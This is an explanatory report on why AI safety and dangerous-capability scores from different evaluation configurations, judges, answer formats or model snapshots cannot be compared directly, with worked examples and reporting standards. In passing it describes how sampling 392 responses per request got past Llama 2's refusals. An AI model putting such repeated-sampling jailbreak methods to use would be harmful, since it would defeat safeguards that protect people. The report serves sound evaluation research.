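Suppose one developer's model report gives a harmful-response rate of 17.7% on HarmBench, and another developer's report gives 4.8% for a different model. Most readers would conclude that the second model is safer. The argument against that conclusion has three premises:

1. A harmful-response rate depends on the evaluation configuration as well as on the model.
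2. The two reports used different configurations, or give too little detail to show that they used the same one.
3. Changing the configuration can move a model's rate by as much as the gap between the reports.

If all three are true, the gap alone does not show that the second model is safer, though it may well be.

The results on judges, rubrics and answer formats support the first premise. The audits suggest that the second is true of most published scores. It can be true even when two reports list the same settings. Li and colleagues ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three widely used harnesses with no examples, no randomness in the choice of tokens and 300 questions each time. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The listed settings matched, but one harness compared the probabilities of full answers while another compared the probabilities of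 the letters A, B, C and D.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. It is true of only some pairs of models, so it has to be checked for each pair.

### Splitting the observed gap

The decomposition used earlier for a results table applies here too. With S(M, c) for the harmful-response rate of model M under configuration c, the observed gap is

S(M₁, c₁) − S(M₂, c₂) = [S(M₁, c₁) − S(M₂, c₁)] + [S(M₂, c₁) − S(M₂, c₂)]

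The first bracket is the *model gap*, and the second is the *configuration shift*. Readers want the model gap but cannot calculate it, because neither report contains S(M₂, c₁), the rate the second model would have had in the first report's set-up.

The rates of 17.7% and 4.8% come from Zhang, who applied 12 judge prompts to the same responses. They belong to Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each under a different prompt. Here the missing number is available, because every model went through every prompt. Under the prompt that gave Kimi 17.7%, Sonnet's rate was 21.9%. The observed gap of 12.9 points is therefore

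(17.7 − 21.9) + (21.9 − 4.8) = −4.2 + 17.1

Kimi looks much worse than Sonnet in the two imagined reports, but under Kimi's prompt it did better. The split can also go through Sonnet's prompt, under which Kimi's rate was 3.9%:

(3.9 − 4.8) + (17.7 − 3.9) = −0.9 + 13.8

The gap between Sonnet and Kimi differs between the two splits because the change of prompt affected Sonnet more than Kimi. There is therefore no single gap between the models, though in this case the same model scores higher in both splits.

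Sonnet had the higher rate under 11 of the 12 prompts. Under the other, Kimi's rate was 8.9% and Sonnet's was 8.3%, a difference of about two responses in 400. The order can also reverse when two reports use different prompts, even if those prompts aren't the most extreme ones. Kimi has the higher rate in 44 (a third) of the 132 ways to give the two models different prompts from the set.

A second pair from the same study behaves very differently. The table shows how far each gap can vary, in percentage points.

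| Gap | Both models under the same prompt | Each model under any of the 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 to +0.6 | −18.0 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 minus GPT-4.1 | +10.1 to +32.3 | +8.1 to +34.3 |

DeepSeek V3's lowest rate, 13.3%, is higher than GPT-4.1's highest, 5.2%. No mixture of these prompts can reverse the models' order, so the third premise is false for this pair. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the smallest gap, 8.1 points, is about four standard errors on 400 requests. A reader who knew only that both reports had used prompts from this set could conclude that DeepSeek V3 had the higher rate. That conclusion would not cover a different judge model, rubric or set of requests.

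### Conditions for comparing success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when attack success rates can be compared. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, that an attack achieves according to a judge. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity defined by what counts as success, the range of goals, the attacker's resources, and how several attempts combine into one result.

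Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the underlying quantities makes sense. *Measurement validity* means that each rate validly measures its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, nobody would conclude from this that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

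Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in a 2023 paper on attacks against Llama 2, an open model. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. However, its method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival had a single response. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83% of the goals. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on this model, though with a different judge.

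Measurement validity can fail even if both reports use the same judge. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, t the share of those that the judge marks as harmful, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. The expected score is

tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from the paper, half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it labels 46% of the first system's responses harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge catches 38 of every 50 harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 8 of every 50 harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15. The scores differ, even though the systems are equally safe, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each.

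Changing the judge has reversed which of two models appeared safer. In 2024 results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Matching the configurations eliminates the configuration shift, but not any judge errors that differ between the models. The comparison of Kimi and Sonnet may have this problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and so scored its own responses. If it scores its own responses more harshly or more leniently than Kimi's, the error could appear under all 12 prompts, so agreement among 11 of them would not rule it out.

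The conditions are also more permissive in another respect, because two evaluators can use different settings and still measure the same quantity well.

### Whether stable rankings are enough

One objection is that settings tend to move all models' scores together, so the models stay in the same order even when their scores change. There is good evidence for this. Models ranked in mostly the same order across Zhang's prompts, the safest and least safe models were the same across Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks, and on questions with a known answer, Hua and colleagues got much steadier rankings from a judge model than from rigid matching.

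But rewording a judge prompt can change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five wordings of a judge prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the ranking never changed. On SQuAD 2.0, where answers are right or wrong, models changed places in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and the average rank correlation was 0.18.

Li and colleagues measure how often two models swap order when the evaluation configuration changes. For each pair, they count the configurations in which each model scores higher, then divide the smaller count by the total number of configurations. Zero means the order never reverses. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. On every benchmark, the largest value for any pair was between 25% and 48%. On XSTest, which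 tests for excessive refusal, all six possible orders of the three models occurred. The models are small and similar in ability, which makes reversals more likely, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a more varied group.

The more serious problem with the objection is that these studies change the settings for every model at once, whereas settings can differ between two separate reports. A stricter judge prompt that raises both Kimi's rate and Sonnet's does not change their order, but applying it to only one of them can. That is why the order of these two models changes under only one of the 12 shared prompts, but in a third of the mixed pairs. Stable rankings are therefore good evidence for trusting a leaderboard that tests all its models under the same settings, but much weaker evidence for comparing numbers from two documents.

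### Whether large gaps are safe

A large gap between two models' scores should be harder to reverse than a small one. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, supports this. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of its 15 models. Strong and weak models stayed clearly separated, but models in the middle, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places in the ranking.

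However, the size of a gap is only loosely related to its stability. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations that varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method. All 26 have counterparts in published evaluations. The table shows some pairs of models ranked next to each other under one reference configuration.

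| Higher model | Lower model | Gap, points | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 21 of 26 |
| Gemma4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 8 of 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma4-E4B | 4.8 | 12 of 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 1 of 26 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 8 of 26 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 0 of 26 |

The widest of these gaps never reversed, but some gaps between models further apart in the ranking did. In the reference configuration, Gemma4-31B led Qwen3-14B by 8 points, which is almost the same as that widest gap, but it fell behind when the options were labelled with digits instead of letters. Gemma4-31B also led Mixtral-8x7B by 25 points, but fell behind it under both configurations that compared the probabilities of the answers.

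These are mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so some of the reversals may come from configurations that were a poor fit for one model's output. The ranking is steadier without the two configurations that use probability scoring, and readers who reject that method for chat models can leave them out. Even so, a reliable gap has to be large compared with how much the settings in doubt can change these particular models' scores, so no fixed number of points is enough for every comparison.

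### Third parties that run every model alike

An outside evaluator who runs every model under one configuration removes the configuration shift. The resulting scores are usually better evidence for comparing two developers' models than the developers' own reports.

Testing two models under the same configuration measures the gap between them only for that configuration. On the sycophancy test in Gringras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 Maverick by 38.0 points when the models answered directly, but by 2.4 points when agent software split each question into parts. Both models had the same configuration in each comparison, and an outside evaluator could reasonably have published either result.

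Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks agreed about as well on adult content, economic harm and physical harm as on fraud. For illegal activity, malware and financial advice, they recommend checking a claim on at least two benchmarks. Agreement was weak on privacy, political campaigning and hate, so a third party's ranking on one benchmark does little to predict the results on another.

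### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Giving models the same prompt can also be unfair if it suits one of them much better. On the legal task described earlier, GPT-5.4 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 43 points with a shared few-shot prompt, but by only 4 points when each model was scored with whichever tested prompt worked best for it.

Two studies of model capability suggest that such cases are common. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) tuned the prompt separately for each model and found that the new rankings agreed only weakly with those from default prompts (average Kendall's tau below 0.5). *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models under five prompting methods. The best-performing prompts raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. They also narrowed the lead of the top model, o3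 Mini, over the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The drawback of tuning is that some models may be tuned more thoroughly than others. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the effect of this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the ranking. A developer that has worked with its own model for much longer than with a competitor's may unintentionally distort a comparison in the same way.

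Which approach is right depends on what the score is supposed to show.

A dangerous-capability test should usually use the best settings for each model, because a serious attacker would look for them. The evaluator should then hold effort constant instead of the prompt, for example by giving each model the same number of attempts, computing budget and expert time. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, both scores then estimate what an attacker with those resources could achieve, so they are comparable even though the prompts differ.

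To compare the risk to ordinary users, it makes sense to test each product as its developer ships it, with its own system prompt and filters. Both products should get the same requests, but giving them the same system prompt would test versions that ordinary users don't use.

Neither reason for varying the settings applies to the scoring. The rubric should be the same for every model, since it defines what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each model. Without these error rates, a reader cannot rule out that the judge is more accurate on one model's style than on another's.

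### What a reader may infer from an incomplete report

A reader who does not know the settings may still know roughly which ones are plausible. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) use that knowledge by listing every admissible way of producing the score and working out the answer to a question under each. These answers form the *identified set*. If the set has one member, that answer holds whichever way the evaluator used, but if it has several, the evidence does not settle the question.

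Qin and Tong's main example applies different success-rate calculations to the same recorded outcomes from AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents. With the published calculation, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against Claude 3.5, 20.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini. Another calculation, which takes account of whether the agent did its useful work, gives 1.3%, 32.0% and 19.7% respectively. Claude is the most robust under all five calculations that Qin and Tong consider. The order of the other two depends on the calculation, so a reader can accept Claude's first place without accepting the full ranking.

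The method's result depends on which calculations are included. Adding one can enlarge the identified set but never shrink it, so a critic can make almost any claim look unsettled by including enough odd configurations, and a developer can protect a claim by leaving some out. Qin and Tong keep disputed options in a separate, wider list and exclude broken evaluators. By that standard, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which marked nearly everything unsafe, should not count as a reason to doubt a comparison.

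The decomposition gives a quick test for readers who know only the spreads. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two models' spreads over the plausible configurations. The configuration shift cannot be larger than w₂, so:

- If the observed gap is larger than w₂, the first model also has the higher rate under the first report's configuration.
- If it is larger than w₁, the same is true under the second report's configuration.
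- If it is larger than w₁ + w₂, it is true under every configuration in the set.

For Kimi and Sonnet, the gap of 12.9 points is smaller than both spreads (13.8 and 17.1), so the test doesn't establish their order. If one report gave DeepSeek V3's lowest rate and the other gave GPT-4.1's highest, the gap would be 8.1 points, which is larger than GPT-4.1's spread of 2.1 but smaller than DeepSeek V3's spread of 24.2. The test would then establish the order only under the prompt used for DeepSeek V3. The full ranges establish it under all 12 prompts, so they are worth having when available.

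A reader usually has to estimate the spread from a study of other models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results give some idea of its size. The table shows the average standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate, in percentage points, when one half of a benchmark stays fixed and the other half varies.

| Benchmark | Its scorer fixed, requests vary | Its requests fixed, scorer varies |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 5.6 | 10.8 |
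| HEx-PHI | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| HarmEval | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 14.2 | 10.7 |

If two reports both used JailbreakBench's strict scorer on different requests, a 20-point gap would probably reflect a real difference in safety. The same gap would be very weak evidence of a difference if both reports used HarmEval's requests with unknown scorers. However, these figures come from 13 small open models, and Zhang's spreads ran from 2.1 to 24.2 points within a single study, so applying the figures to a particular model can be badly wrong.

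Partial disclosure can narrow the range considerably. In Li and colleagues' study, the three models ranked in the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 configurations that compared answer probabilities. When the models wrote free text, up to 36% of configurations produced a different order from the majority. For these models, a reader who knew that both scores came from answer probabilities could have relied on their order, provided both scores used the same one of the 12 configurations.

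Knowing the judge's accuracy helps in a similar way. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that limits on a judge's error rates give limits on the true rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives α = (S − f) / (t − f), where S is the reported rate. Suppose a report gives 20%, and checks against human labels show that the judge catches 80% to 95% of harmful responses (t) and wrongly flags 2% to 10% of harmless ones (f). The true rate (α) is then between 12% and 23%. A second model with a range of 30% to 40%, calculated the same way, would be less safe by this measure, even if the two reports used different judges. Both judges would have to be checked against the same definition of harm, each on responses from the model it scored.

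When a report doesn't fully explain how it counted its results, readers can sometimes also calculate a range for the missing figure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The report does not give the total number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. A competing model with a rate of 5% per response on the same test would clearly be worse, but one with a rate of 0.5% could be better or worse.

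Readers usually lack the records for this kind of analysis. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. They could reconstruct an earlier published claim from the available evidence for only 14 of them.

Even if two reports used the same settings, some differences between their safety scores would be uninformative, because harmful responses are rare in some categories. If one model gives a harmful response to 1% of requests and another to 0.5%, a test with 400 requests has only a 19% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 requests for each model, roughly nine times the size of HarmBench.

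## Comparing safety scores of successive models

Developers also compare safety scores between their own models. A developer preparing a release usually has an older model on the market, and an easy way to argue that the new model is acceptable is to show that it scores no higher than the older one on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### The relative argument

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the forum's member companies, calls this kind of comparison a relative capability assessment. For biological weapons, a developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. The developer can argue that the new model is acceptable if it is less capable than one that was acceptable without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that safeguards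 made acceptable and gets similar safeguards.

Under the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, available in *AI Act Documents*, a faulty comparison of safety scores can remove the outside checks that might have exposed the error. A developer that has signed the code can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than a safe reference model on every relevant benchmark. The code allows for a negligible margin of error and for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer then does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the status covers the whole model, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its model report.

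The safety scores of two successive models are comparable only if both come from the same evaluation settings. If the settings differed, the change in score combines the difference between the models with the effect of the new settings on the old model's score. If the new settings make the test harder, they lower the score and can hide a rise in capability.

### A virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used an early version with 350 questions, in which the model had to pick one correct option. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify all the correct options, and used it to test o3 and the earlier o1. Reed and colleagues compare the results.

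| Format | o1 | o3 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct option | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Identify all correct options | 35% | 44% | +9 |

A reader who took o1's score from the first row and o3's from the second would see a 15-point fall, although the harder format shows a 9-point rise. The model gap is +9 points and the configuration shift is −24:

44 − 59 = (44 − 35) + (35 − 59) = 9 − 24

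The early version also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for all of the 24 points.

The first row shows that matching configurations are not always enough. The two models scored the same in the same format, so o3 met the condition of scoring no higher, but the results in the harder format suggest that it was better at troubleshooting. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. Saturation at 59% would be unusual, and sampling error could also explain the equal scores. If the two results are independent, their difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so equal scores rule out only a true rise of more than about 6 points (at the one-sided 95% level).

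Human scores also depend on the format. OpenAI gave an average human baseline of 40% for the easier version, while SecureBio's experts scored 22.6% on the harder one. o3 scored 44% on the harder version, almost twice the experts' score, but comparing that 44% with the 40% baseline would make the model look roughly equal to the experts. Reed and colleagues' own chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the model's score in the easier format with human scores from the harder one, which makes the model look better relative to humans. They disclose this mismatch.

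The number of questions has also kept changing. SecureBio reported 322 in April 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that do not need images. A label such as "VCT, 45%" could therefore refer to several tests.

### Rerunning one of the models

Evaluators can make the scores comparable by running the old model under the new configuration, or the new model under the old one, and publishing both scores. SecureBio did this by running o1 in the harder format, so o1's 35% in that format is the right figure to compare with o3's 44%.

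Running the new model with the old settings can make it look less dangerous than it is, for instance if an old token limit cuts off its reasoning. If the developer instead reruns the old model with the new settings, they may suit that model badly and make the increase in danger look larger than it is. That error leads to some unnecessary testing, while underestimating the new model could lead the developer to release a dangerous one. A developer that can do only one rerun should therefore usually rerun the old model.

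OpenAI's *GPT-5* report includes such a rerun. Its cyber range test measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish in a simulated network. OpenAI had expanded the test from two scenarios to five and raised the number of trials on the easier scenarios from 16 to 30, so it tested o3 and ChatGPT agent again. ChatGPT agent, which had failed all 16 trials of one scenario in its own report, solved that scenario in one of 30 trials in the rerun.

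OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of trials. This is plausible, because a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average will fail 16 in a row 58% of the time. One of the new models, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved the same scenario twice, only one more success than ChatGPT agent had in the rerun. Compared with the old result, this would have looked like a new ability. One success in 30 trials is still enough to put OpenAI's main measure, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, at 40%.

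The same report gives SecureBio's ten-run averages on the harder virology format as 42.0% for o3 and 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking. This 0.6-point difference is about one standard error, whereas a comparison with o3's earlier score of 44% would suggest a drop of 2.6 points. On SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge, gpt-5-thinking scored 47.6% and o3 scored 44.1%. A developer using the EU's rule would have to argue that this 3.5-point increase was minor.

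A rerun also has to use the right version of the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that readers should generally not compare its results directly with earlier reports' scores that are not in its table, because graders, datasets and other details change. The table includes scores for older models, but only for their latest versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* report likewise uses recent snapshots for comparison. Using recent versions is a sensible way to show customers how the new model differs from what they have been using, but it is weaker support for the relative argument, which depends on the snapshot that the developer originally judged acceptable. If updates have made an old model more capable, a new model could match its latest version and still be more capable than the original.

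Safety scores also depend on which safeguards were active during each test. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biological content filter switched off. This version refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the figure for GPT-5.4 included refusals by the filter, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how the released model would behave.

How much work a rerun takes depends on the type of test. Ten runs of a 322-question test require only 3,220 responses. OpenAI's cyber range has five scenarios, each run 30 times under two conditions, so it requires 300 long agent runs for each old model. Studies that measure how much a model helps human novices are the hardest to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as extremely resource-intensive, and each repeat needs new participants because people who have already done the task are no longer novices.

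### Linking two series of scores

One overlapping run is enough to compare two models under one configuration, but not to convert a series of old scores to a new scale.

Using one model's results to correct another's score for a change of format assumes that the change affects both models equally. In SecureBio's tests, the harder format lowered o1's score by 24 points and o3's by 15. If SecureBio had run only o1 in both formats, a reader might have added 24 points to o3's 44% in the harder format and estimated that it would score 68% in the easier one. It actually scored 59%. If SecureBio had instead run only o3 in both formats, subtracting 15 points from o1's score in the easier format would have given 44% in the harder one, the same as o3, and hidden the 9-point rise from o1 to o3.

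With more overlapping models, an evaluator can test that assumption by fitting a line:

new score = α + β · old score

If β is 1, the new version only shifts every score by α, and one overlapping model can give a rough estimate of the shift. If β is not 1, the new version also stretches or compresses the gaps between models' scores. Fitting a line then takes at least two overlapping models, and checking how well it fits takes at least three.

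Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, applied this check to METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the time. Seven models had scores on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the measure. On a logarithmic scale, β was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a horizon twice as long on the old version corresponds to one about 2.3 times as long on the new version. The interval only just excludes 1, but β stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out each model in turn.

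Seven models are still too few to link the versions precisely. Costa calculates that a sample like this would reliably detect a departure from a β of 1 only if it were about 25% or larger. If the noise and the range of scores stayed the same, detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared models for the METR versions and about 23 for a similar comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro. Choosing models from across the whole range of old scores could reduce these numbers.

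Whether a constant correction looks adequate also depends on the scale. For the six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, β was 1.31 on raw percentages, which suggests that a constant correction is wrong, but 0.98 on the log-odds of a correct answer, which suggests that it is adequate. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more reasoning, so no correction can make it the same test as MMLU.

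### The effect on trend lines

A change of format can distort the trend in virology scores. If o1's score comes from the easier format and the later scores come from SecureBio's harder one, the series is 59% for o1, 42% for o3, 41% for gpt-5-thinking and 52% for the pre-release GPT-5.5. This makes GPT-5.5 look worse at practical virology than o1. With o1's score from the harder format, the series starts at 35% instead, and GPT-5.5 scores 17 points higher than o1. This comparison is much better but still imperfect, because the number of questions may have changed and SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

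Changing versions can also change how fast a trend appears to rise. If models' time horizons double every six months on METR's version 1.0, a β of 1.206 means they double about every five months on version 1.1. At those rates, the horizon would reach 32 times its present length in 30 months on the old version and 25 on the new one. A chart that switches from the old version to the new one partway would show progress speeding up even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

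More data points do not help much if they share a source. In Costa's sample, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's version 1.1 programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme could affect most of the trend. Costa recommends that forecasters state the benchmark version, the link between versions and the protocol along with the predicted date.

### When the old model is no longer available

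If a setting was not reported, evaluators can still fix the comparison by running the old model again and replacing its old score. If the old model is no longer available but its settings were recorded, they can run the new model under those settings. If they have neither the old model nor its settings, they cannot fix the comparison in either way.

Providers can retire models soon after they are evaluated. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Dipankar Sarkar checked on 17 August 2026 whether the fifteen models in a study from May and June were still available from the same provider. Ten had been retired, some on 16 June and the rest on 15 July, including four of the eight in the main ranking. Some were open models that people with enough hardware may still be able to run, but the provider's exact set-up would be hard to recreate. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, only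 the developer can rerun it, and only if it has kept the weights.

Retirement also leaves fewer models available for linking. When Sarkar ran a second set of tests, only four models overlapped with the first. Their rankings in the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, but with four models this was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

Sarkar originally reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, and one DeepSeek model had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later noticed that the test software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded slow responses as connection failures. A currently available model took 77.7 seconds to answer a similar request, so the time limit may well have caused the original failures. Sarkar could not establish the cause and withdrew the finding, which can no longer be checked because the DeepSeek model has since been retired.

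Other parts of the study remained usable because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. With saved responses, an evaluator can apply a new extraction rule or judge to an old model's answers, but cannot determine how the model would have responded to a different prompt or a higher token limit. The EU's code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. The summaries they publish need only describe the results at a high level, so outsiders may still lack the settings when a model is retired.

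## Why settings go unreported and what reporting standards require

Lack of space can't explain most unreported settings, because a token limit is one number and a model snapshot is one name. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three core items on their checklist would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. Full prompts are longer, but a supplement or code repository can hold them. Researchers have suggested several other reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

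### The reasons and the evidence for them

Settings sometimes go unreported because nobody recorded them. Facchini's 2025 records lack the model name that the API returned with each response. People who test a chatbot often can't record the snapshot, since none of the seven chatbot developers that Abraham and Bucknall checked states which snapshot is running. These cases don't show how common the problem is. Missing records are a weaker explanation for tests run with a harness, whose logs often contain the temperature and token limit.

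Settings plausibly go unreported out of custom, though nobody has tested this. Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers rarely report scaffolding or the use of several agents together, and that reporting norms have adapted slowly as models gained new settings. These findings would fit with researchers copying the methods sections of older papers, but the two state that they did not investigate the cause.

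Interviews provide some direct evidence that lack of time contributes to incomplete reporting. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation. One, who develops evaluations and writes reports on them, said that reports leave out how evaluators were chosen and trained because evaluators are short of time and some believe that the technical details are enough to show a test's quality. This is one person's account, and it concerns the background of the evaluators, not settings such as temperature. Three interviewees also described a conflict between careful evaluation and the commercial pressure to release models quickly.

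Filling in forms takes time too. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists are burdensome, that they make teams repeat work already done for model reports, and that evaluators have not widely adopted such documentation in the past. The burden depends on the form, however. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote sample answers for all 28 criteria of their reporting standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. Their sample answer on elicitation takes roughly a page. The time required therefore better explains why reports omit accounts of elicitation than why they omit a token limit.

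Developers may also want to protect their methods. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts, outside evaluators and people familiar with testing at the major companies, and changed or removed criteria that these people flagged as potentially sensitive. The paper doesn't break down how much of this concern was commercial. Developers may also hide settings because they benefit when readers can't see that a favourable score came from a favourable set-up. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies in many industries have strong incentives to influence how audits are reported, but it is conjecture that any particular developer has hidden a setting for this reason.

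The last two reasons come from official advice. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, recommends withholding part of a test set because later models may train on anything published. Withholding only a few questions is not enough, since a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training data. The post also advises evaluators to withhold weapons-related questions and answers, as well as techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, which attackers could use as instructions.

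Preventing misuse and keeping test questions out of training data are good reasons to withhold questions, model answers and attack prompts. They don't justify leaving out the temperature, token limit or model snapshot, which would help with neither weapon-making nor training on the test. Papers and leaderboards also omit these settings for public tests of arithmetic and general knowledge, where there is little to protect. Secrecy can therefore explain only a small part of the gaps the audits found. Habit and lack of time are more likely explanations for the rest, but there is little direct evidence for either.

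### What the standards ask for

STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to grade three model reports, covers chemical and biological benchmarks. VERSIO-AI, the checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor, has 13 items for research papers that test a named model on an applied task. Evaluation Cards take their test-run data from the Every Eval Ever database. The Canadian post covers evaluations of all kinds and, like the other three, is voluntary.

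The table compares them field by field. The VERSIO-AI column is based on the item titles, and the Evaluation Cards column lists the inputs to the check for missing settings.

| Field | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Cards | Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Description; sample prompts for full credit, if possible | Prompting strategy | Prompt template | System and user prompts |
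| Few-shot examples | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Answer extraction | Answer format; scoring details that readers could not guess | Not named | Not named | How the measure is calculated, such as a formula or code |
| Judge | Model; sample prompt for full credit | Not named | Not named | Model version and prompt |
| Snapshot | Version tested, and whether it is the released one | Exact identifier | Not part of this check | Version |
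| Sampling | Strategy, such as best of several; temperature and token limit for full credit | Sampling parameters and number of runs | Temperature, top-p, token limit | Temperature and any other setting that could affect results |
| Elicitation | Tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning, attempts to get past safeguards | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffolding | Reasoning | Kind of user and use that the test represents |
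| Date of the test | Not required | Date or range of dates | Not named | Not named |

STREAM is the most thorough on elicitation, but it requires the temperature and token limit only for full credit. A report can get partial credit by describing how the model was prompted, how responses were sampled and whether tools or scaffolding were used. In Verma's runs, the token limit alone changed a GSM8K score by more than 40 points, so a report could get partial credit and still omit the setting that matters most.

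VERSIO-AI is stricter about the model's identity and the date, which are common gaps in research papers. Its main weakness is that no item title mentions answer extraction or the judge. VERSIO-AI acknowledges that the choice of judge can affect results and that its own audit did not track it. The omission is serious for harmful-response rates, because Zhang shows that rewording the judge prompt can move one model's rate by 20 points.

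The Canadian post is the only one of the four that plainly asks for both the judge's version and its prompt. It is also the least formal, with no scoring system or list of required fields, and evaluators have to decide which "other settings" could affect the results.

The standards also differ in which sources they accept. STREAM counts only what is in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule because they want readers to have all the evidence in one place. Evaluation Cards gather records from many sources. Reuel and colleagues describe the format as permissive, because a record with only some of its fields filled in is still useful. A setting published only in a run log could therefore be included in an Evaluation Card but would not count under STREAM.

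Audit Cards record who carried out the evaluation, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. For details of the test itself, Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to the guidance for each type of evaluation. An Audit Card could help a reader decide whether to trust an evaluator, but it would not supply the unreported settings.

### Drafts and official guidance

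VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, with a 60-day period for public comment. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks the exact model version, a clear statement of what kind of capability it claims to measure, or the reasoning mode where the model has one. The checklist's separate specification bases its rule on the model version and the test date instead. They have not yet reconciled the two rules, so a journal adopting the checklist would have to choose one. Under the first rule, a paper could pass without giving its prompt, token limit or test date.

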